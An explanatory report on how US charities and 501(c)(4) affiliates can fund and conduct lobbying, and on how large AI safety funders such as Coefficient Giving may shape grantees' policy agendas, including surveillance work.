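An electing charity with a $5 million budget could spend none of its $400,000 lobbying allowance if all its income came from project grants that ban lobbying. It couldn't even pay staff to sign a coalition letter against H.R. 8035. A ban on "advocacy" or "attempts to influence public policy" could also prevent the charity from filing a court brief or commenting on an agency's rules, neither of which is lobbying.

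With $5,000 in unrestricted money from individual donors, a charity could pay staff to work on several sign-on letters, as long as it recorded their hours and charged them to that money. A group with any unrestricted income therefore can't plausibly blame grant terms for its failure to sign one letter, though it could more reasonably blame them for not hiring a full-time lobbyist.

The director can often find out what a grant may pay for from the purpose stated in the award letter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published sample letter for grants to companies, for example, has a blank for the purpose. A purpose such as "to test AI models for dangerous abilities" rules out a surveillance report, even one that doesn't mention a bill, but "general support" doesn't. The fund also requires recipients by default to release their intellectual property openly, so a charity should read the terms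 even if it has no plans to lobby.

A charity that finds a lobbying ban in a draft agreement can ask the foundation to replace it with the statement that the IRS accepts. It can also offer a budget that shows its lobbying costs as a single figure. Alliance for Justice notes that the law requires only a split between lobbying and other costs, and that the foundation doesn't need a final report showing which activities its money covered. Instead of banning lobbying, a cautious foundation could give less than the full non-lobbying budget. The factsheet mentions 85 percent as a possibility, which for the $500,000 project would be $340,000 of the $400,000 non-lobbying budget.

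### Which kinds of donors can pay for lobbying

A group can't always tell from a funder's name which rules apply. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that several bodies award the grants its staff recommend. These bodies include the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4). The staff who investigate grants work for an LLC that makes no grants. Two groups could deal with the same programme officer but receive money under different laws, so each should ask which body will pay.

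| Source of money | Can it earmark a grant for a charity's lobbying? | Can it support a 501(c)(4)? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No | Yes, but not for lobbying |
| Donor-advised fund | Depends on the sponsoring charity | Some can, but many refuse |
| Public charity | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | Yes, including for lobbying within that limit |
| Company or LLC | Yes, unless a charity or foundation owns it | Yes, on the same condition |
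| Individual | Yes | Yes, for any lawful work |

Private foundations can fund a 501(c)(4) only if they exercise "expenditure responsibility." According to Alliance for Justice's *How to Fund a 501(c)(4)* (2021), this means the foundation looks into the group before making the grant, signs an agreement that forbids using the grant for lobbying or campaign work, collects reports, and declares the grant to the IRS. Many foundations have preferred to fund only charities because of the extra work. But a foundation could pay a 501(c)(4) to study the data broker loophole, and the group could then use its other money for lobbying.

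A public charity that makes grants has more choice. It can fund a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying or earmark a grant for another charity's lobbying, but the money counts towards its own lobbying limit. General support for another charity may not count at all. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Gives Community Funds Leeway on Advocacy* describes a private ruling in which the IRS reached that conclusion for Alliance for Justice. Such a ruling protects only the organisation that requested it, but it shows others how the IRS is likely to view similar grants.

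Donor-advised funds are harder to classify. The money legally belongs to the charity that sponsors the fund, so the sponsor's policy matters as much as the donor's wishes. Many sponsors don't allow grants to 501(c)(4) groups, but Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, lists donor-advised funds as one way to fund such groups. Sponsors give to charities that lobby, or that have affiliates which support campaigns, at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other donors, so they don't avoid politics in general.

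Companies and individuals can pay for lobbying without these restrictions, but a gift to a 501(c)(4) costs an individual more because the donor gets no charitable deduction. Under the federal rules in force since 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000 and save up to 35 percent of that, or $341,250, which reduces the cost of the gift to $658,750. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $658,750 for the same after-tax cost.

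### AI safety funders and 501(c)(4) groups

In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that had closed for lack of money, searched AI safety funders' published grants for support to 501(c)(4) groups. The former employee found little outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported several, including the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode.

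Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, publicly listed one grant to a 501(c)(4) group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the Government Surveillance Reform Act in 2026. The Future of Life Institute had its own 501(c)(4) and rarely funded others, although it had recently made a grant to Encode. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, didn't fund 501(c)(4) groups. The review found no such grants from two smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. It also found none from Longview Philanthropy, but Longview publishes few of its grants.

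Most of these findings come from past grants, not written policies. A funder that lists no 501(c)(4) grants may have a rule against them, or may not have received an application it liked. The review's author also had a personal stake in the question, having worked for a group that couldn't raise enough money, and argued that funders should support more advocacy. The list may still be accurate, but this is a reason to check a funder's current policy before ruling that funder out.

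The $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows why it matters which body pays. Its stated purpose was general support, which doesn't show whether the group could use it to lobby. The review identifies Good Ventures as the source. If the money came from the Good Ventures Foundation, the agreement would have had to forbid lobbying, because the recipient was a 501(c)(4). If it came from the funder's own 501(c)(4), the group could have used all of it to lobby.

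The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids this difficulty by having a company pay some of its grants. In one round, Survival and Flourishing Corp was listed as the source of about $1.6 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules require nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a host that has it. Read literally, that excludes a 501(c)(4) applying on its own, so such a group should ask the fund before applying.

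### How much of the money goes to advocacy

The same 2025 review estimated what share of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, the kind of work that 501(c)(4) groups do. Less than 2 percent of the published grants went to such work. After allowing for unpublished grants and individual donors, the author was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field's funding put it at 1 to 10 percent, with 2.5 percent as a best guess. The author guessed that all AI safety spending came to about $800 million a year, so a 2.5 percent share would be $20 million for direct advocacy.

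The $20 million figure is very uncertain. It is 2.5 percent of an estimated $800 million in total spending. The 2.5 percent is one person's best guess rather than a count, and a share of 1 to 15 percent would give $8 million to $120 million. The $800 million is also a guess, with a range of $400 million to $2 billion.

Unpublished grants are the main weakness in the estimate for the whole field, because funders have particular reasons to keep political grants private. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and has named US policy advocacy among the areas its AI team supported. It sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets those funds support confidential projects. If a tenth of the $50 million went to 501(c)(4) groups, that would be $5 million, or a quarter of the estimate.

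Counts of published grants can also miss relevant ones. In 2026 another writer searched Coefficient Giving's list of 158 AI grants from 2025 for policy work and found three. A reader quickly named five that the search had missed, each worth over $1 million. All five went to charities or to projects that charities host, so counting them wouldn't have raised the share for 501(c)(4) groups. But they show that policy work gets more money than 501(c)(4) advocacy does. A charity that lobbies within its limits hardly appears in the 2.5 percent figure, even though it might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on lobbying.

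The dollar amount has probably risen since 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that works on AI safeguards and child safety, which equals the review's estimate for a full year. That gift may not count as AI safety funding, since it came from an AI company and the group's agenda is broader than catastrophic risk. Total funding has also grown. The OpenAI Foundation, which became a separate grantmaker in 2025, now supports work on the safety of AI models, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Advocacy's share of the total could therefore have stayed low even if the groups that lobby have far more money than before.

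## Using a 501(c)(4) organisation to lobby without the cap

A charity that wants to lobby more than its limit allows can set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation. The two can share a board, an office and most of their staff. But the charity can pay for the new organisation's lobbying only within its own limit, so the new organisation needs donors who will give without a charitable deduction.

A charity's own lobbying allowance will often cover a one-time campaign, such as opposing a single surveillance bill. Schadler and Ratliff (2024) write in *The Connection*, a legal guide from Alliance for Justice, that setting up a 501(c)(4) may not be worth the trouble for such a campaign. A 501(c)(4) makes more sense for a group that plans to lobby heavily for years or wants to endorse candidates.

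### Why the Supreme Court allows the arrangement

The main authority is *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. Taxation With Representation, which campaigned on tax policy, had taken over from two earlier organisations: a charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. The new group wanted to do all of this as a single charity so that donors could deduct gifts that paid for lobbying. The IRS refused it charitable status because lobbying would be a substantial part of its work, and the group sued.

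The group argued that the limit penalised free speech, but all nine justices disagreed. They treated tax exemptions and deductions as subsidies, much like cash grants, and held that the right to speak doesn't include a right to have the public pay for it.

The group also complained that veterans' organisations could lobby without limit and still receive deductible gifts. The justices replied that Congress may reward veterans, and that the rule didn't depend on what anyone said. They added that the case would be different if Congress used subsidies to suppress ideas. A law that limited charities' lobbying only when it opposed surveillance would therefore be much easier to challenge than the present limit.

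The justices pointed out that the group could go back to its old structure. As far as they could tell, the IRS required only that the two organisations be separate corporations and keep records showing that tax-deductible gifts didn't pay for lobbying.

Justice Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, thought the limit was constitutional only because charities could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. A charity that lobbies too much loses its exemption for everything it does, including work unrelated to legislation, and Blackmun considered this a penalty for speech unless the charity had that alternative. In his view, the charity also had to control the affiliate, because a charity that can't speak for itself gains little from another group's freedom to speak. If the IRS tried to limit that control, or to stop the affiliate from lobbying explicitly on the charity's behalf, Blackmun would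 have found the whole scheme unconstitutional.

Three justices can't make binding law, but later Supreme Court decisions endorsed Blackmun's approach, according to *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* (Mayer, 2024). Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected it in a 2013 dissent. Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues that the right policy depends on why Congress limits charities' political work. If Congress only wants to stop deductible gifts from paying for politics, separate accounts are enough. Congress has reason to count a close affiliate's political work against the charity if it thinks politics is incompatible with being a charity, although the Supreme Court would have to change its position first.

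In 2023 the House Ways and Means Committee asked the public for information about nonprofits' political activity and said it was concerned about the relationships between charities and 501(c)(4) groups. For now, such relationships are legal and common. Mayer notes that the National Association of Realtors has eight affiliated nonprofits, and that one person runs both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its charity.

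### Setting up the affiliate and keeping it separate

*Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a training text for IRS staff by Thomas and Kindell, lists the conditions for treating a 501(c)(4) as separate from the charity that created it. The affiliate must be separately organised and have its own records and bank accounts. People who work for both organisations must divide their time according to what they do for each, and the organisations must split other shared costs reasonably. If they neglect these formalities, the IRS may treat the affiliate's activities as the charity's own, especially if the charity subsidises them.

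An affiliate that endorses candidates needs much stricter separation from the charity than one that only lobbies. If the IRS attributed the affiliate's work to the charity, lobbying would count towards the charity's lobbying limit, which may have room for it, but any campaign work would break the ban on charities taking part in election campaigns.

The founders usually incorporate the affiliate under state law, adopt bylaws, elect officers and open a bank account. They must notify the IRS within 60 days, but they don't have to apply for recognition of the exemption. Incorporation may not protect the charity if nobody treats the two organisations as separate. If, for example, the charity's director signs the affiliate's contracts in the charity's name and pays its bills from the charity's account, the IRS could argue that the affiliate is merely an arm of the charity.

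The same people can sit on both boards if the affiliate only lobbies. Thomas and Kindell describe a 1973 court case in which the judge noted that the IRS had accepted identical directors and officers at the ACLU and its charity. Shared directors still have to act as two boards. In an example from Schadler and Ratliff, the directors hold one organisation's meeting, adjourn it, and then start the other's, with separate minutes. They fail to act as two boards if they hold a single discussion of H.R. 8035 and nobody records which organisation decided to oppose it. If the affiliate will also support candidates, most of the charity's directors should ideally not sit on the affiliate's board.

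One organisation can employ all the staff if the other pays for its share of their time. The charity is often the better employer, because its staff can generally qualify for federal student loan forgiveness for public service workers. If a charity pays an analyst $120,000 a year, including benefits, and the analyst spends a quarter of their time lobbying on Section 702 for the affiliate, the affiliate owes the charity $30,000. Schadler and Ratliff advise paying within 30 to 60 days, and overpaying rather than underpaying when the right share is unclear.

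Many groups split each employee's pay between the charity and its affiliate by a fixed percentage, which can become inaccurate when a bill moves suddenly. If congressional leaders added the Section 702 renewal to the defence bill, three employees might spend three weeks lobbying on it full time. At $150,000 a year each, their time would cost about $26,000. If the affiliate kept paying only its usual share, the charity would pay for lobbying that it hadn't recorded. Employees whose work changes often should keep timesheets.

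The organisations can divide the rent in proportion to staff time. If employees spend 40 percent of their time on the affiliate's work, the affiliate pays 40 percent of the rent. A free desk or free use of the charity's mailing list would be a subsidy from the charity, so the affiliate has to rent the list if it wants to ask the charity's supporters for money.

The charity also has to watch how the affiliate uses its research. A report on AI and purchased location data doesn't become a problem just because the affiliate lobbies on the same subject. But if the charity compiles legislators' votes on Section 702, the affiliate generally can't use that record in advertisements for or against candidates.

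### Moving money between the two organisations

An affiliate can give its charity unlimited money, but the charity needs a written agreement to give money to the affiliate. A charity can pay its affiliate to do research or public education without using any of its lobbying allowance, provided the agreement restricts the grant to that work and the charity keeps records of how the affiliate spent it. The grant can't cover the affiliate's general overheads or fundraising.

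A charity's grant for its affiliate's lobbying counts towards the charity's own limit, so careless drafting can lead to a tax bill. Suppose an electing charity with a $5 million budget gives its affiliate $150,000 to fight H.R. 8035, and the agreement doesn't say how much may go to grassroots lobbying. If the affiliate spends at least $150,000 on grassroots lobbying that year, the whole grant counts as grassroots lobbying by the charity. The charity would then be $50,000 over its $100,000 grassroots limit and owe $12,500 in tax.

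The charity could have avoided the tax by capping the grassroots portion at, say, $30,000 and requiring records to prove it. It would then have counted $30,000 as grassroots lobbying and $120,000 as direct lobbying. If it did no other lobbying, it would have been well within both limits.

A charity can lend money to its 501(c)(4) affiliate, but this is risky. The affiliate has to pay market interest and offer adequate collateral, which a new group may not have. If it fails to repay, the IRS may see the loan as an improper transfer of charitable money. The charity also can't lend for campaign work.

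Schadler and Ratliff call raising the first money one of the most difficult hurdles for a new 501(c)(4). They suggest approaching donors who have already reached the annual ceiling on charitable deductions, since these donors lose no tax benefit that year by giving to an organisation that can't offer a deduction. For a small group that relies on two or three foundations, finding even one such donor may be harder than completing all the paperwork.

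### How AI groups divide their work

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco charity that does research and trains people for the field. According to Impala's profile, *Center for AI Safety Inc*, the charity had a budget of $7.2 million and revenue of $10.2 million in 2024. Its major funders included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which both sponsor donor-advised funds. No funder supplied half of its revenue.

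The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for laws to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its tax filing for 2024, republished by Siviq, shows revenue of $3.6 million and spending of $2.4 million. It had four employees and two voting directors. It paid $501,237 in lobbying fees and almost as much in legal fees. It named only one bill in its description of the year's work, California's SB 1047, which it co-sponsored and which dealt with the safety of the most capable AI models. The description doesn't mention surveillance.

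The Action Fund probably did more lobbying than the charity could legally have done itself. On a budget of $7.2 million, the 501(h) formula would allow the charity about $510,000 of lobbying a year. The Action Fund's lobbying fees alone would have used all but $9,000 of that, before the charity counted any time its own staff spent on bills. The Action Fund's total lobbying can't be read directly from the filing, because some of its $2.4 million paid for research and events.

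The two organisations share a name and a website, yet the Action Fund answered "no" when the tax form asked whether it was related to any other organisation. That answer can be correct because, as Schadler and Ratliff explain, a charity and a 501(c)(4) are not "related" on this form if they operate independently and no third body controls both. A critic who looks for affiliates only in the section on related organisations could therefore miss this one, and the charity's filing alone does not show the half a million dollars in lobbying fees.

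The main organisation of Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4), so the group could endorse the Government Surveillance Reform Act in its own name without using up any lobbying allowance. A charity arm can take tax-deductible gifts for research and education.

At the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, the charity is the main organisation and a 501(c)(4) operates beside it. A wealthy charity has a particular reason to want a 501(c)(4), because its own lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million.

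### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, was most worried about biological weapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual loss of human power to machines.

The group's main proposal was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small federal office block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. It would also have made large sellers of specialised AI chips report to the government. The group published the bill in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and officials a smaller one.

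By the time the group ran out of money in 2025, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. It endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed supporter of a bill to develop checks on people who order synthetic DNA. It sent Congress 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress, for which a charity would have lost its tax exemption.

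Green-Lowe then published an appeal for donations. The group's usual funders had not given it enough to continue, and without new money it would close within 30 days. It closed later that year. A former employee wrote afterwards that nobody really knew how much the work had achieved, since the group had mostly been building relationships for when Congress might be ready to act.

The director blamed a bias towards research among AI safety funders. By the director's estimate, US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and funders' own teams had about four people with academic backgrounds for every one with advocacy experience. The director also complained that the five largest funders didn't score most applications against written criteria. The group never learned how many meetings, press mentions or edited bills the funders expected for their money. The director argued that without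 written criteria, grantmakers could unconsciously favour the kind of work they knew best.

This account is plausible, but it comes from a director whose applications had failed. The figures on funders' staff rely on the director's own reading of online profiles, and a grantmaker's background doesn't show why a particular application failed. Vague criteria would also have made it harder for research groups to get funding, yet many of them got it.

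The former employee gave more weight to the group's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders told the former employee that such problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. Green-Lowe also said that much of the original team left soon after the first professional hires, and that the group had no fundraiser until October 2024. Until then the director managed the staff, worked on legislation and wrote every funding application.

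The two explanations are compatible. According to the former employee, funders worried that a weak advocacy group could take up time that legislators would otherwise give to better groups, or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. A funder with those worries would demand more of an advocacy group than of a research group, and visible staff problems would count heavily against the advocacy group.

Evidence from other groups suggests that the Center's own problems mattered. The Action Fund's 2024 revenue was about five times its 2023 revenue, so some donors were willing to fund a 501(c)(4) to lobby on the same kind of risk. The filing doesn't list them, and the Action Fund had the advantage of an established charity with the same name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported the Center for AI Policy more than once, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal to fund advocacy.

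Neither the director nor the former employee suggested that a position on surveillance cost the group any money. Surveillance law was not among the priorities that Green-Lowe described. The closure alone therefore does not prove that funders punish criticism of surveillance.

The group's legal form reduced the number of possible donors. The former employee estimated that foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes account for about 38 percent of US giving, and that they often can't support a 501(c)(4). Some can, so the group lost access to less than 38 percent of giving, but AI safety groups depend on institutional funders more than most charities do.

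The group may not have needed to be a 501(c)(4) for all of its work. Its congressional meetings usually lasted half an hour. If each took six hours of staff time, including preparation, at $100 an hour, its 406 meetings over two years would have cost about $122,000 a year. An electing charity that spent $1 million a year, a plausible budget for a staff of about six, could have spent $175,000 of it on lobbying. Drafting and promoting the model bill might have taken the charity over that limit. But it could have used foundation grants to publish the research papers, comment on agency rules and host the expert panels. A much smaller 501(c)(4) could then have handled the endorsements and any lobbying above the cap.

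## Working out how the largest funder affects a group's agenda

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has published a lot about what it supports. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of its money, has publicly explained why he stopped paying for some kinds of work. This evidence comes mainly from disputes over animal welfare, the moral status of AI systems and conservative AI policy, and none of it directly concerns surveillance. It helps explain how a funder's preferences can influence a group, but it can't settle whether Coefficient Giving would mind a grantee signing a letter against H.R. 8035.

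### What Coefficient Giving says it supports

The funder described in detail what it wants from policy groups in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, which it issued under its old name. It invited proposals in six areas:

- technical tools for governing AI, such as tests of what models can do
- detailed proposals for government policy
- rules for the companies that build the most capable models
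- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- analysis of how AI might develop and cause a catastrophe

None of the six descriptions mentions surveillance. The funder would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects only if they were relevant to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to such risks. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, shows the same exclusion under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving, so the rule remained after the name changed in November 2025.

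Concentration of power fits these priorities better. In AI safety, the term means the risk that a few people use AI to take control of a country or the world. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote in the forum thread *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that the funder was unsure which AI risks were most worrying, and gave loss of control and concentration of power as examples. Forethought, a research group that has studied AI-enabled coups, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of problems. Coefficient Giving recommends 80,000 Hours to people new to the field.

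How a group frames its surveillance work could therefore decide whether the work qualifies for funding. A study of how a president could use AI to find and arrest opponents during a coup might count as analysis of a catastrophe. A campaign to make agencies get a warrant for location data would have a harder time qualifying, because the group would have to argue that agencies' purchases of this data matter on a global scale. Both projects could use the same research into what AI can infer from purchased data.

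Coefficient Giving also prefers problems that other donors neglect. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, about the criticism that donors like it don't invest in American democracy. Berger answered that it does spend money to help the United States flourish, but doesn't spend more partly because other problems get less support.

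A programme officer could likewise decide that surveillance isn't neglected, since EFF, the ACLU and CDT already work on it. A rejection on those grounds would not show whether the funder agreed with the applicant. The applicant could reply that privacy groups know the law but may lack staff who can test AI models, and that this part of the subject is still neglected.

### How much of the field's money it controls

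Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy work when describing them, so its full AI spending may be higher.

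The 2025 commitments equalled 44 percent of $800 million, the guess for the whole field in the review of advocacy funding. That guess is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from 18 to 88 percent. Commitments can also cover several years of spending.

The size of a single grant may matter more to a group than the funder's share of the field. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is about $23 million a year, nearly half of what Longview directed to all its grantees in 2025. A group that lost a grant of that size would struggle to replace it.

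Donors other than Good Ventures supplied roughly a fifth of the money the funder directed across all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger has written that these donors care about different causes and that their money isn't interchangeable. If Good Ventures doesn't want to pay for a surveillance project, another donor still might. Muehlhauser cautions that these donors decline most of the recommendations they receive, although one of them often accepts in the end.

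### Whether a dominant funder acts like a sole buyer

In 2026 the founder of an advisory firm for major donors compared Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The adviser accepted that AI safety has other funders, but thought that for many groups none of them could become the main funder if Coefficient Giving left. A group's survival can then depend on one programme officer's uncertain judgement, and the field can come to share that officer's blind spots.

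The adviser had also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is first-hand evidence that groups consider the funder's opinion before they act, but the adviser didn't name the organisations or say what they decided. A group that asks what its funder will think may still go ahead with the idea. The adviser also works on global health, so the meetings may not have involved AI groups.

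The adviser disclosed a financial interest in the argument. The firm advises wealthy donors and the adviser manages a small fund, so both could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

There is a reasonable case for leaving grantmaking to a few experienced people. Skilled grantmakers are scarce, and new foundations would probably hire them away from existing ones or make worse grants at first. Separate funders can also unknowingly pay for the same work. A large funder can move quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

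Another argument for concentrating funding is that a harmful project needs only one funder to approve it. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Having more funders also helps good projects on unusual subjects. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of liking a proposal on AI and surveillance, the proposal has a 10 percent chance of support from a single funder, but about a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten funders deciding independently will support it. The chance would be lower if the ten had hired similar people and read the same research, because they would tend to reject the same proposals.

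### Four ways a funder's priorities reach a group

A funder can affect a group's agenda through its choice of which groups to fund, the purpose of each grant, the group's fear that its grant won't be renewed, and the people the group hires. Each leaves different evidence, so a critic has to show each one separately.

A funder can shape the field simply by choosing which groups to support. If Coefficient Giving funds ten groups that test AI models and none that work on surveillance, the field will seem uninterested in surveillance even if no group has changed its plans. Published grants show only the successful applicants. To show that surveillance work counted against rejected applicants, a critic would need their applications and preferably the funder's reasons. It would be useful to compare two groups with similar staff and records, only one of which proposed work on surveillance.

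Applicants often can't find out why a funder rejected them. Open Philanthropy told applicants not to expect feedback on their first short application in most cases. Muehlhauser writes that most guesses about why the funder rejected something are wrong, and that it often turns down work it considers good because another funder is a better fit. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many good proposals even as its spending grows. A single unexplained rejection is therefore weak evidence of the funder's reasons.

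The purpose of a grant is easier to check, because a group can show the award letter and the budget. Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for project grants. It expected groups seeking general support to plan work similar to their past successes, and advised groups with very different plans to apply for a project grant.

A group that has spent five years testing models for dangerous abilities might now want to hire two people to work on purchased data. Under that policy, the funder might suggest a separate project grant, and the group would then have to show that the project had major relevance to catastrophic risk. A group that kept to model testing would not have to show this. The policy therefore makes it easier, without banning anything, for a group to continue its existing work than to start on surveillance.

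Fear of losing a renewal can affect a group even if its funder has never expressed a view. Suppose a group with a $5 million budget gets $3 million a year from Coefficient Giving, and signing a coalition letter would take $1,000 of staff time. If the director thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the group will lose its next grant because it signed, the expected loss is $30,000 in one year's funding, 30 times the cost of the staff time. A cautious director might refuse to sign for that reason alone.

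*Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* explains why people find this risk hard to judge. If someone at the funder takes offence at a public comment and later rejects the commenter's application, the commenter will never learn why. Caution therefore makes sense even if such grudges are rare. Gooen's example is hypothetical.

Grantees appear to speak freely on some subjects. Muehlhauser writes that the funder has supported hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental points, and that several grantees regularly criticise leading AI companies in official communications. Most of the examples Muehlhauser later listed were social media posts by individuals, and the list wrongly included two journalists at an outlet the funder hadn't supported. The posts show that people connected with the funder feel able to attack AI companies under their own names. They are weaker evidence of what a group will say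 officially, and they don't criticise intelligence agencies.

Habryka, a critic who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied in the same thread that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz was riskier than criticising the grantmaking staff. He called this his best guess and gave no example of a group that had lost funding over such criticism.

To prove that a group avoided the topic of surveillance out of fear of its largest funder, a critic would need internal evidence, such as board minutes, emails or a statement that staff drafted and then withdrew because of the funder. A change in behaviour could also help. If a group began to comment on Section 702 soon after it found a second large donor, fear would plausibly explain its earlier silence, although the group might instead have hired someone who knew the subject.

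The largest funder can also affect a group's agenda through hiring, which works more slowly and doesn't depend on anyone fearing the funder. Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes that train people for the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now takes around 100 people in each cohort and that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A group that recruits mainly from programmes like this will get people who know how to study AI models, but it may have nobody who can explain how a surveillance court approves targeting procedures.

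The funder also looks for people to start new organisations. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment notice from its AI governance team, advertised for someone to headhunt founders. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people with ambitious plans. If the funder chose a founder for a particular task, the new group would probably leave surveillance off its agenda from the start, so outsiders would have no change of course to observe.

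Job advertisements and staff biographies can show whether a group has ever looked for expertise in surveillance law. If it hasn't, the funder isn't necessarily the cause, because the founders may never have been interested in the subject. In a public letter, Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But a funder that recruits founders and helps plan their organisations has more influence than one that waits for applications.

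### The Good Ventures decision of 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and stopped planning to enter new causes in the near term. Berger announced the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. Berger apologised to the grantees who had lost funding and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk.

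Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas. People on the forum named work on wild animals and invertebrates, and Berger confirmed that some of the affected work concerned AI. One subject Good Ventures declined to enter was whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

Moskovitz answered questions at length under the announcement. He later deleted his account, and the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, according to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with Habryka. A copy of his old profile page still shows the most important comments under his name.

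Moskovitz said that every area he funded took some of his energy, which was more limited than his money. He found this harder to accept where he lacked conviction, and gave insect welfare as an example. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He objected when people reduced these concerns to worry about his reputation.

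He may still have thought the abandoned work was worthwhile. He hoped other donors would take over research on the moral status of AI, and said he had enough to do with AI safety. Similarly, a donor who agrees with a group seeking money for surveillance work could tell it that the work is worth doing but someone else should pay for it and defend it.

Habryka argued that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions. He expected this to discourage people from following an argument to an unpopular conclusion. His organization, Lightcone, ran the forum LessWrong and worked on AI safety but could no longer get Good Ventures money, so he had a personal stake in the dispute. Moskovitz partly accepted Habryka's description, saying that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to draw broad boundaries.

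Moskovitz responded to the charge that he was discouraging people by writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He added that he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. The admission is limited because he was relying on Habryka's account of how other people felt. He was probably referring to the funder's own staff rather than grantees, since he had just been discussing the staff and mentioned that he didn't work in the office.

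Fear among a funder's staff could still affect a surveillance group. In the podcast, Habryka claims that staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they recommended only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation. If he is right, a programme officer might drop a surveillance proposal that Moskovitz would have approved. The podcast's hosts acknowledge that the interview is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

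### Limits on conservative AI policy

Politics was another limit, and outsiders learned about it slowly. In November 2024 Muehlhauser posted a long comment clarifying what the funder supports. He described AI policy work with conservatives as urgent and said that the team recommended such work to "several funders". A reader asked whether it meant anything that Good Ventures wasn't among the funders named. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said "some time ago" that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

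Muehlhauser rejected the stronger claim that Good Ventures avoided everything even slightly right of centre. He said that its grantees regularly worked with Republicans, that other donors had millions of dollars available for conservative groups, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka disagreed, and thought the funder's earlier choices had kept it from meeting people who could do the work. Neither produced a list of rejected proposals that would settle the question.

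On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. It also became open to research on the moral status of AI, which it had declined to enter the year before. Berger didn't consider this a huge change, since Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then.

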